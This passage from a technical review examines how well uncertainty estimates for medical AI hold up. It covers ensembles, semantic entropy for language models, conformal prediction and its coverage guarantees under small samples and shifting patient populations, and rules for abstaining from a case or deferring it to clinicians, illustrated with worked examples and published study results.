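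The 2019 benchmark that did most to establish ensembles found that they degraded least under distribution shift. Newer comparisons of image classifiers mostly agree, but ensembles can still perform badly under shift. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested them on severely corrupted versions. The deep ensemble classified only 57.5% of these correctly, and its expected calibration error was 0.206, meaning its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. On clean photographs, even Monte Carlo dropout had a calibration error of only 0.021.

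The same paper examined BatchEnsemble, a lower-compute substitute whose members share most of their weights, and found it inferior to separately trained networks. Gillis and Trappenberg report that its members compute almost the same thing. Yet *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), which used tabular data instead of images, ranked it first under distribution shift on a census data set. On a breast cancer data set, BatchEnsemble, dropout and a deep ensemble tied on one of the main measures. The method that gave the highest epistemic uncertainty also varied by data set.

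Differences between methods can also be small on medical images. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) compared methods for outlining tumours and found a calibration error of 0.037 for dropout, 0.030 for a deep ensemble and 0.030 for the two combined. All three classified about 96% of pixels correctly. The outlines were substantially less accurate on out-of-distribution scans, and this drop was much larger than the differences between methods. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) found a clearer gap on street scenes, where ensembles of four networks were better than dropout with ten runs at withholding doubtful answers and detecting unfamiliar content, though they were not the best calibrated.

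The quality of an uncertainty estimate can depend more on the underlying network than on the estimation method. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested object detectors, which locate things such as people and vehicles in pictures, on images very unlike their training photographs. On pictures of tattoos, the accuracy of a detector called Faster R-CNN fell by about 76%, and the entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, nearly doubled from 0.80 to 1.57. The accuracy of another detector, RT-DETRx, fell by 69%, but its entropy barely changed. A safety system that watched for rising uncertainty would have had a warning that Faster R-CNN was failing, but almost no warning about RT-DETRx.

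In work from 2025 and 2026, a method's rank depended on the network, the data and the kind of distribution shift, so a published ranking is weak evidence of how well a method will work in a particular hospital or car. That work produced no better all-round method than the deep ensemble.

### Language models: token probabilities and stated confidence

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The simplest uncertainty score averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so an answer made of improbable tokens scores high. This score mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. If a model would write "pulmonary embolism" 40% of the time, "PE" 30% and "a blood clot in the lung" 30%, each phrase has a low probability even though all three give the same diagnosis.

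Users can also ask the model how confident it is. This takes almost no extra computation, but Gillis and Trappenberg describe such self-reports as fragile because their calibration varies widely with how the model is asked and gets worse under distribution shift. A related score, P(true), is the probability the model gives to the token "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true.

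### Semantic entropy, worked through

Semantic entropy avoids the wording problem by comparing the meanings of repeated answers. Suppose a doctor asks for the most likely diagnosis for a 34-year-old woman with sudden chest pain and breathlessness four days after a long flight. The software puts the question to the model ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.

A second program then groups the answers, putting two together only if each implies the other. It would group "collapsed lung" with "pneumothorax", but not "pericarditis" (inflammation of the sac around the heart) with "a heart condition", because a heart condition need not be pericarditis. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair may need checking in both directions, so the grouping can take up to 90 checks.

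| Meaning | Wordings | Answers | Share p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lung | "pulmonary embolism" (3), "a blood clot in the lung" (2), "PE" (1) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| Collapsed lung | "pneumothorax" (2), "collapsed lung" (1) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| Inflamed heart sac | "pericarditis" (1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |

*HalluScan* (2026) gives the version of the formula that simply counts answers:

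H = −Σ p log₂ p = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 = 1.30 bits

Treating each wording as a separate answer would have given 2.45 bits, with most of the increase coming from synonyms. If all ten answers had meant a clot in the lung, the semantic entropy would have been zero regardless of wording. *CoE* (2026) describes another version that weights each answer by its token probabilities instead of counting answers.

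Researchers have built semantic entropy into several medical prototypes. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) put each question about a medical image to GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 15 times, had the same model group the answers, and rejected the question if the entropy was above a threshold. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) applied semantic entropy to repeated lists of possible diagnoses and sent cases above a threshold to a supervising program for review.

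### Results on medical questions

In written question answering, semantic entropy has generally performed better than other uncertainty scores. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) measured how well several scores separate wrong answers from right ones.

| Questions | Token-level entropy | P(true) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 0.678 | 0.790 | 0.842 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.758 | 0.670 | 0.787 |
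| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.835 | 0.573 | 0.841 |

The gap between token-level and semantic entropy is widest for biomedicine and almost disappears for arithmetic, perhaps because biomedical answers can be reworded with synonyms more easily than numbers can. P(true) is useful on biomedical questions but little better than chance on arithmetic, so success on one kind of question does not guarantee success on another.

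*Mind the Gap* (2025) also found that semantic entropy performed best overall on written clinical questions, even with a model of only about three billion parameters. Models specialised in biomedicine or step-by-step reasoning did not consistently give better uncertainty estimates than general ones. *Calibrated?* (2026) reports that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorts both the accuracy and the confidence of language models on medical questions.

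The results are much worse when the question is about an image. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, tested eight uncertainty scores on 12 models with 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight types of medical image. The most accurate model answered only 47% of the questions correctly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.66, depending on the model. The best score for most models was the probability of the token for the chosen option, which requires generating only one answer, but its AUROC was never above 0.72.

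For the most accurate model, the quality of the uncertainty scores closely followed its accuracy on each type of image. The scores worked best on MRI scans, where it answered 69% of questions correctly. It answered about a third correctly on endoscopy images and tissue slides, and no score was of much use there, although a hospital would want warnings most where the model is weakest. The link between accuracy and score quality was weak or reversed for some other models.

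Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct." Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model, but average uncertainty rarely rose and sometimes fell. The clinical equivalent would be a patient whose disease is missing from the list the software considers.

More encouragingly, uncertainty on the original question gave some indication of which correct answers would turn wrong after the researchers changed the options. For the most accurate model, the best uncertainty score predicted this with an AUROC of 0.80 when they only added the "none" option, and 0.65 when they also removed the correct one. The 12 models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and better models may well produce better scores. The test without the correct option is more worrying, because accuracy collapsed without a matching rise in uncertainty,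 even in models whose scores were somewhat useful on the original questions.

### Why agreement is not truth

Repeated sampling estimates how likely a model is to give each answer. If a model gives the same wrong diagnosis 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). They would agree just as often if the diagnosis were right. A thousand samples would estimate the 95% more precisely but still wouldn't show whether the diagnosis was correct.

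*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes from tests on TruthfulQA that semantic entropy detects uncertainty rather than incorrectness. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Language models learn these misconceptions from human writing and repeat them consistently. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, a small difference compared with the variation within each group, and it distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.58.

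The same reasoning applies to the other methods that rely on agreement. Five networks trained on the same data can all have the same gap in knowledge, and 20 dropout runs of one network are even more alike. Agreement shows that an answer stays stable when the random seed, the active units or the sampled tokens change, but these changes add no information about the patient.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers to a question can still be evidence that the answer is correct, but only where agreement has predicted correctness before. Suppose a model answers unanimously on 60 of 100 questions about MRI scans, and 54 of those answers are correct. On 100 questions about tissue slides, it is also unanimous on 60, but only 25 are correct. A unanimous answer then deserves 90% confidence for MRI scans and 42% for tissue slides, even though the entropy is zero for both. A hospital can learn how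 much confidence a unanimous answer deserves only by testing the model on cases with known answers, from the same kind of patient and image.

Known answers can also be used to train small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. The probes in *The Confidence Manifold* reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92, which suggests that internal activity contains information about correctness that repeated samples do not reveal. Because probes learn from labelled examples, they can also be unreliable on cases unlike those examples. *CoE* points out that semantic entropy within one model cannot detect disagreement between two models that each answer consistently. Comparing the models' answers can detect it, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes.

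Premise 1 therefore holds for some errors and fails for others. In the screening example, suppose an ensemble of five networks replaces the single classifier and misses the same ten patients. The networks disagree about the seven with the common form, whose scans lie close to the decision boundary, but all five are confident that the three with the rare form are healthy. If doctors re-examine the 500 people with the most uncertain predictions among the 9,415 the ensemble did not flag, they find the seven but none of the three. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 97%, but the programme still finds only two of the five people with the rare form. A distance method might pick out the other three if their scans look unusual, but not if the rare form looks like healthy tissue.

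## Conformal prediction and what its guarantee covers

Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to turn a model's uncertainty scores into sets of possible answers. The developer chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and the method guarantees that the sets contain the true answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any kind of model, even an inaccurate one.

A set such as "pneumonia or cancer" lists possible diagnoses, one of which should be correct. A large set indicates uncertainty, and a hospital can pass such cases to a doctor. Premise 2 requires the stated confidence to hold for the individual patient, so it matters what the 90% is averaged over.

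### Building a set

Most applications use a version called split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give instructions that amount to five steps:

1. Train the model, and do not change it afterwards.
2. Set aside n new cases with known diagnoses for calibration, and choose a score that is high when the model disagrees with a diagnosis. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that diagnosis.
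3. Compute the score of the true diagnosis in each calibration case, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, where α is the chosen error rate, and round up to a whole number k. The kth smallest score is the threshold.
5. For a new patient, compute the score of every possible diagnosis, and put into the set each one whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose the software chooses among pneumonia, tuberculosis and lung cancer. With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 25% for cancer and 5% for tuberculosis gets the set "pneumonia or cancer". A patient with a probability of 92% for pneumonia gets "pneumonia" alone.

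Angelopoulos and Bates note that this score produces the smallest sets on average but tends to miss the true diagnosis too often in difficult groups. A popular alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities from the most likely diagnosis down to the one being scored, and the other steps stay the same.

### Why the sets reach 90%

The proof's only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that every order in which the calibration cases and the new patient could have arrived is equally likely. Patients drawn independently from one population are exchangeable, but a new patient from a hospital with different scanners may not be exchangeable with the calibration cases. The assumption also fails if the developer trained the model on the calibration cases, because their scores would then be too low.

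The new patient's true diagnosis has a score too, although nobody knows it yet. Together with the 99 calibration scores, that makes 100 scores, which can be sorted from lowest to highest. If the 100 cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. If it is, at most 89 calibration scores are lower, so the new score does not exceed the 90th smallest calibration score, and step 5 includes the true diagnosis in the set. Tied scores can raise this coverage above 90% but cannot lower it.

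The "+ 1" in step 4 counts the new patient. Using the 89th score, which is about 90% of the way through the 99, would give only 89% coverage. With only eight calibration cases, k is 9 but there is no ninth score, so every set has to list every diagnosis.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model, but a poor model produces large or uninformative sets. If the scores were random numbers, the sets would be random selections of diagnoses, which would still have 90% coverage but would be useless to a doctor.

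### One calibration set

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as patients. A hospital normally calibrates once and uses the same threshold for every patient, so the relevant rate is the realised coverage, which is the coverage for the particular calibration set it drew.

Each calibration score lies at some percentile of the scores that all future patients would have, and the realised coverage is the percentile of the threshold. If the 99 cases are independent, their percentiles are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 90th smallest of 99 such numbers follows a known distribution, which Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, brought into the analysis of conformal prediction:

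realised coverage ~ Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1)) = Beta(90, 10)

Its mean is 0.9 and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) = 0.09/101, which gives a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The spread shrinks as the calibration set grows:

| Calibration cases | Threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th smallest score | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
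| 99 | 90th smallest score | 90% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 999 | 900th smallest score | 90% | 0.9 points | Below 0.01% |

With 99 calibration cases, the realised coverage has a 46% chance of falling below the 90% target. Raising the threshold to the 94th smallest score cuts that chance to 6% but makes the prediction sets larger. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that these calculations require independent cases from one population, whereas the average guarantee needs only exchangeability.

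Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (December 2025) that the average guarantee gives hospitals a false sense of safety. Advocates often mention that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, but Kladny and colleagues object that this matters only to someone who keeps recalibrating on fresh cases, which they consider infeasible in a clinic.

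Researchers trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue in nine classes, then calibrated it many times on separate small sets. With ten images per set and a 90% target, 19% of the calibrations gave less than 85% coverage. The problem disappeared with 200 images per set. A similar failure rate would be expected with other data, because with ten cases and a 90% target the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage is then below 85% whenever all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the population's scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

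The theorem still holds despite the critique, and Angelopoulos and Bates had already recommended about 1,000 calibration cases. Kladny and colleagues also say that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large. This seems too strong, since 99 independent cases give a 94% chance of at least 85% coverage. But a hospital may have only ten cases of an uncommon disease, and the critique is right about calibration sets that small.

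### The individual patient

Even if the hospital's own calibration set gives exactly 90% coverage, that figure is an average over patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

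Marginal coverage is the share of all cases, taken together, in which the prediction includes the true answer. In the screening example, the program that declares everyone healthy would meet a 99% target for marginal coverage while missing everyone who is sick.

Vovk proved that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual, meaning every possible combination of scan, age, history and so on, in every possible population and still be informative. The theorem applies when no exact combination of inputs has a positive probability of occurring, as with continuous measurements. For practically every patient, a method with this guarantee must then include each possible diagnosis in its prediction set at least 90% of the time. With ten possible diagnoses, the sets would contain at least nine on average. If the prediction is a number, the interval must be infinitely long at least 90%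 of the time.

The proof compares the real population with a second one that is almost identical. For any patient and any diagnosis, however absurd, the second population differs only in that one person in a million has exactly that patient's inputs and the chosen diagnosis. In that population the diagnosis is correct for anyone with these inputs, so a method with the guarantee must include it for them at least 90% of the time. But a sample of 1,000 cases from the second population has only a 0.1% chance of containing any of the added people. The method therefore nearly always receives the same data as it would from the real population, so there too it must include the diagnosis at least 89.9% of the time. This bound approaches 90% as the added group gets rarer. The same argument applies to every diagnosis, so the method must include each one at least 90% of the time.

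The theorem allows a method to cover most individuals well in practice. It rules out guaranteeing this without further assumptions, such as that patients with similar inputs have similar risks. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the uninformative sets appear in every population with such detailed inputs, including ordinary ones, because the guarantee must also hold in strange ones.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would avoid the problem, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. They proved that no method can do substantially better. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group as small as 5 in 10,000 patients, the crude method would need 99.9975% coverage overall, and at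 least 39,999 calibration cases before it could exclude any possible outcome from a prediction set.

*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) notes that many recent methods aim for stronger guarantees than marginal coverage, but these limits remain. The practical way around them is to name the groups in advance. A developer can compute a separate threshold for men and women, or for each age band, and the original proof then applies within each group. As with calibration within groups, each group must be large enough and recognisable before the diagnosis. (A similar method computes a threshold for each true diagnosis, which is important for rare diseases.)

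### What the sets contained in medical studies

A prediction set can include the true diagnosis and still mislead a doctor with the other diagnoses it lists. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, using smear samples from a hospital in rural Kenya. Three neural networks sorted small image tiles into normal cells, low-grade changes, high-grade changes and artefacts. The researchers applied three conformal methods to each network and compared the prediction sets for 438 test tiles against labels from four experts.

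At a 95% target, the sets contained the experts' majority label for 89% to 98% of tiles, depending on the network and method. On average, they listed 1.6 to 2.5 of the four categories, and 18% to 37% of the listed labels were ones that no expert had given. Across all the target levels tested, a set matched the experts' labels exactly only about a third of the time. This is a demanding standard, since the experts agreed only moderately with one another. A set had the same number of labels as the experts gave far more often, in 58% to 93% of tiles. The sets were better at indicating that a tile was ambiguous than at listing the plausible alternatives.

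High-grade changes, the abnormal category of most concern, made up 52 of the 1,441 calibration tiles, or 3.6%. In a population with that mix, a method could miss every high-grade case and still reach 95% coverage overall. The study does not report coverage by category, so its high overall figures do not show how safe the prediction sets were for the women most at risk.

The sets also did not reliably grow when the images were unfamiliar. When Hagos and colleagues added noise to the tiles, the sets grew for only one of the three networks. Images of bone marrow, which were new to all three networks, enlarged the sets for a different one. Conformal prediction takes its scores from the network, so a network that assigns high confidence to unfamiliar images will give small sets for them.

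Set size can be a poor warning of error even on familiar images. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026) classified 17,778 low-resolution CT images by organ. A standard method tuned for small sets reached 93% coverage against a 90% target, but listed more than one organ for only ten images. It missed the true organ about 1,200 times, and gave a single answer in all but four of those cases. Tuning for even coverage across set sizes instead raised coverage to 96% and listed several organs for 1,244 images, but about 690 images still received a single wrong answer. The researchers write that their approach makes the 90% apply to "every patient", but they also acknowledge that no method can guarantee even coverage without more assumptions.

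Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, examined two collections of skin lesion images, one from mostly white patients (4,654 test images) and one from Asian patients (1,274). Overall coverage was close to the 80% target in both. They also broke down the results for the first collection by age and sex. In every age band, the true class was among the two most likely in the set for 80% to 100% of images of each lesion type. In the Asian collection the range was roughly 70% to 90%.

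These figures are encouraging, but they do not measure coverage within each group, so they cannot show whether the 80% held for, say, women under 30. The Asian collection also lacked data on age and sex. The paper describes conformal prediction as giving an uncertainty bound for each individual. Each patient does receive a different set, but by Vovk's theorem the 80% cannot be a guarantee for that patient. In one of the paper's examples, the set for a dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, consisted of three other diagnoses, with basal cell carcinoma at the top.

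In radiotherapy the unit of prediction can be smaller than a patient. Borden, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification of U-Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, studied software that outlines the heart and lungs so that doctors can limit the dose to them. They used 138 CT scans from breast cancer patients and built a set for every pixel, with a 90% target. Among the cross-sections in which doctors had outlined both lungs, the software drew a heart that was absent from the doctors' outlines 28.7% of the time. (Some of these may have been real hearts, since outlining practice changed over the 18 years in which the hospitals collected the data.)

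The sets helped to identify false outlines. As the researchers raised the target coverage from 90% to 99.5%, the number of pixels marked as certain fell faster in false outlines than in true ones. In one analysis, a cut-off on that rate would have removed 136 of 237 false heart outlines, but also 94 of 944 true ones. This is evidence for premise 1, that uncertainty ranks errors above correct answers. It offers little evidence for premise 2, because the study does not report the coverage that the sets achieved, and because most pixels lie far from the edge of any organ. Average coverage could be 90% even if the sets were mostly wrong at the edges, where a small shift can change the dose.

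### When the patients change

All the guarantees so far assume that new patients resemble the calibration patients, which may not hold when the new patients come from elsewhere. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated a classifier on one collection of 140 pancreatic tumours and tested it on another of 150. The classifier used gene activity to assign each tumour to one of two subtypes, which respond differently to chemotherapy. By the usual measures, the model used to build the prediction sets transferred well, with an AUROC of 0.938 and an expected calibration error of 0.031.

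The sets did not transfer well. At a 95% target, three conformal methods reached about 85% coverage and a fourth reached 78%. The method with the highest coverage, 85.3%, put exactly one subtype in every set, so its coverage equalled its accuracy and its sets could not show which tumours were uncertain.

The original calibration set had nine cases of the rarer subtype, and a 95% guarantee for one subtype needs at least 19. Increasing the nine to thirty did not solve the problem. Coverage rose to 93% at the 95% target but was only 82% at a 90% target. Yasar and colleagues conclude that the difference between the collections was the main cause. The labels may also explain part of the shortfall, since two standard ways of assigning the subtypes agreed on only 71% of the tumours in the second collection.

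One repair for such a shift is to weight the calibration cases. Suppose 20 of 100 calibration patients are over 70, but half the patients at the new hospital are. Each older patient then gets a weight of 50/20 = 2.5 and each younger one a weight of 50/80 = 0.625, and the threshold becomes the score at which the weighted share reaches 90%. (The full method also gives the new patient a weight, as the "+ 1" does in step 4.)

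Weighting the calibration cases to match the new hospital's patients restores the average guarantee under three conditions. First, patients with the same inputs must have the same chances of each diagnosis at both hospitals, although the mix of patients may differ. Second, the weights must be correct, but developers usually have to estimate them. Third, the population that supplied the calibration cases must include every kind of patient found at the new hospital, because weighting cannot make up for a kind that is missing.

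Weighting did not change coverage for the pancreatic tumours, which was 84.7% with and without it. Yasar and colleagues estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. In a separate check on the genes that define the subtypes, such a classifier did little better than chance (AUROC 0.58). If the mix of tumours was that similar in the two collections, the weights had little to correct, and the problem probably lay in the relation between gene activity and the assigned subtype.

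Online adjustment, another repair, drops exchangeability altogether. The system changes its error setting after each case:

new setting = old setting + γ × (target error rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the steps. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the setting by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.1 points. These changes balance only when one case in ten is a miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% however the patients change. This can happen slowly. If the setting starts at 10%, the average miss rate can still differ from the target by as much as 9 points after 1,000 cases and just under 1 point after 10,000.

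This guarantee requires someone to find out the true outcome soon after each prediction. That is realistic for a forecast of tomorrow's blood pressure, but much less so for screening, where few people with a negative result have a further test and a missed cancer may take years to appear. The guarantee is also an average over time, so a month of high coverage for one group of patients can offset a month of low coverage for another.

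The simplest fix is to recalibrate at the new site. When Yasar and colleagues did this with labelled tumours from the second collection, without retraining the classifier, coverage rose to 98% at the 95% target. But about 61% of the prediction sets were then empty or contained both subtypes, so those tumours had to go to an expert. At an 80% target, coverage was 89% and only 7% of tumours needed referral.

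Conformal prediction therefore supports only a weaker version of premise 2. The stated confidence holds on average over patients like those in the calibration set, and within groups that the developer chose beforehand and had enough cases to calibrate, but it remains an assumption for the individual patient. Even the weaker version depends on premise 5, that the evidence covers the people on whom the system is used. A hospital can check this with about 100 local cases whose diagnoses are known. That would usually be enough to detect a drop in coverage from 95% to 85%, but not a failure confined to a rare form of the disease.

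## Abstention and deferral to a human

A system that estimates its own uncertainty still needs a rule for when not to answer, and someone has to handle the cases it declines. Premise 3 of the safety argument requires that whoever receives those cases handle them better than the system would have.

### Risk is not uncertainty

Abstention (giving no answer) and deferral (passing the case on) are both responses to uncertainty. Hospitals also use models for triage by risk, which puts the patients most likely to be seriously ill first. A patient can be at high risk with little uncertainty, or at low risk with a lot of it. Suppose an ensemble estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

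| | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 90%: treat now | 60%, ranging from 20% to 95%: examine urgently and run more tests |
| Low risk | 1%: routine care | 8%, ranging from 0% to 30%: repeat the measurements or ask a doctor |

Kompa and colleagues want doctors to concentrate on patients who are predicted to be critical with high confidence, but also to examine those whose predictions are uncertain. A system that sent doctors only the high-risk patients would never show them a patient whose predicted risk was low but uncertain.

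### Chow's rule

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based approach to refusal to a 1970 paper by Chow. Let an error cost 1 and a refusal cost c, and let p be the patient's probability of disease. The answer "healthy" is wrong with probability p and "disease" with probability 1 − p, so the better of the two has an expected cost of whichever is smaller. The system should refuse when

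min(p, 1 − p) > c

With c = 0.2, the model answers only when p is below 20% or above 80%. If c is 0.5 or more, it never abstains, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule does not need exact probabilities. At c = 0.2, a patient at 88% and a patient at 96% get the same answer because both are above 80%. Errors in the probabilities matter only when they move a patient across a threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

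In medicine a miss usually costs more than a false alarm. If a miss costs m and a false alarm costs f, the system should refuse when

c/m < p < 1 − c/f

Suppose m = 100, f = 1 and c = 0.2 in the screening example, so the system abstains when the probability of disease is between 0.2% and 80%. The 585 people whom the classifier flags each have a 15.4% chance of disease, and the system refers them all to a doctor. The other 9,415 each have a 0.1% chance, and the system clears them all, including the ten who have the disease. These decisions are right given those probabilities, so the missed cases result from the classifier's scores rather than the decision rule.

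So far a refusal has had a fixed cost, as if the human who takes over were always right. A more realistic version splits the cost into r, for the reviewer's time, and h, the reviewer's chance of error on this particular case. With the cost of any error back at 1, the system should defer when

r + h < min(p, 1 − p)

If the software has a 30% chance of being wrong about a blurred scan and r = 0.05, deferral helps only if the doctor would be wrong less than 25% of the time on scans like this one. Deferring to a doctor who errs on 10% of all scans but 35% of blurred ones would make matters worse. But if the software's chance of error is 8% and the doctor's is 1%, the system should defer even though it is fairly certain.

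### The risk-coverage curve

A developer who has not fixed the costs can plot what every possible limit would achieve. The risk-coverage curve uses two quantities, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines in a general form:

coverage = answers given / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / answers given

This "coverage" is unrelated to the coverage of conformal prediction sets. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes how to draw the curve. The developer ranks the test cases by confidence, counts the errors in the most confident share, and repeats the count for shares of every size.

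The table does this for the ensemble of five networks from the section on estimating uncertainty. The ensemble flags the same 585 people as the single classifier and misses the same ten patients. The table assumes that the flagged people are the most uncertain, that the seven missed patients with the common form are the next most uncertain, and that the three with the rare form are among the 1,000 people the ensemble rates safest.

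| Cases refused | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 505 | 5.05% |
| 300 | 97% | About 251 | 2.6% |
| 585 | 94.2% | 10 | 0.11% |
| 1,085 | 89.2% | 3 | 0.03% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 3 | 0.06% |
| 9,000 | 10% | 3 | 0.30% |

The risk falls steeply at first because the ensemble stops giving false alarms. After that, further refusals raise it, because the three confident misses remain while the number of answers falls. Many researchers summarise the curve by the area under it, which can depend heavily on a few errors of this kind. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore recommends dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of cases. By that measure, the last three rows all have a risk of 0.03%.

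Neither version includes outcomes for the refused patients. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) assigned such patients to a separate pathway for review by radiologists and counted them as neither diagnosed nor correctly classified. A system can therefore have a low selective risk even if every patient it refuses receives poor care.

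### Learning to defer

The extended rule needs an estimate of h, the human's chance of error on each case. Learning to defer estimates h, directly or indirectly, from past cases where both the human's answer and the true answer are known. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the approach to papers from 2018 and 2020 that trained the predictor and the deferral rule together. A later version keeps the predictor fixed and trains only the deferral rule, which suits hospitals because they usually cannot alter the software they buy.

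*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed mainly by researchers from Google and DeepMind. CoDoC decides when to defer to a clinician and leaves the diagnostic software unchanged. It learns from the software's score, the clinician's decision, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test in each past case, and it never uses the image. For each score, it estimates how much more often the clinician is right than the software, and it defers where the clinician has the advantage, typically at intermediate scores. It smooths these estimates because, with few cases, many deferral thresholds would fit the data equally well.

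The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In England, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
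| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With CoDoC set to reduce false alarms, human readings fell from 2.1 per case to 0.7. The headline result was 25% fewer false positives, but the drop calculated from the specificities in the table is about 20%. In a US data set, CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% at the same sensitivity of 96.7%, but that test included only about 30 cancers.

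CoDoC also helped with three of five commercial programs that select people for tuberculosis testing from chest X-rays. To find out why it failed with the other two, the researchers let it train on the test answers and use up to ten score ranges for deferral. Even then, deferral brought almost no improvement, because these two programs' scores did not identify cases where the radiologists were better.

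These results come from replaying recorded decisions. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical" and note that none of it took place in a clinic. The replay assumes that a clinician who receives a deferred case would make the same decision as the clinician in the records, who worked without AI.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later deferral system for liver scarring that cut radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model was better at recognising early scarring, a kind of difference that deferral can use.

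*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learning to defer on radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The usual method, which assigns each case to either the software or a radiologist, achieved 92.0% accuracy, the same as the software alone. Adding a third option, deferral to a radiologist who also sees the software's output, raised accuracy to 97.5% while deferring 38% of cases. The best result needed only the name of the condition as input, so the gain probably came from learning who reads each condition best rather than from identifying difficult images. The study also pooled up to ten radiologists into one average reader, whereas a hospital would defer to an individual radiologist.

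### Deferred cases are harder

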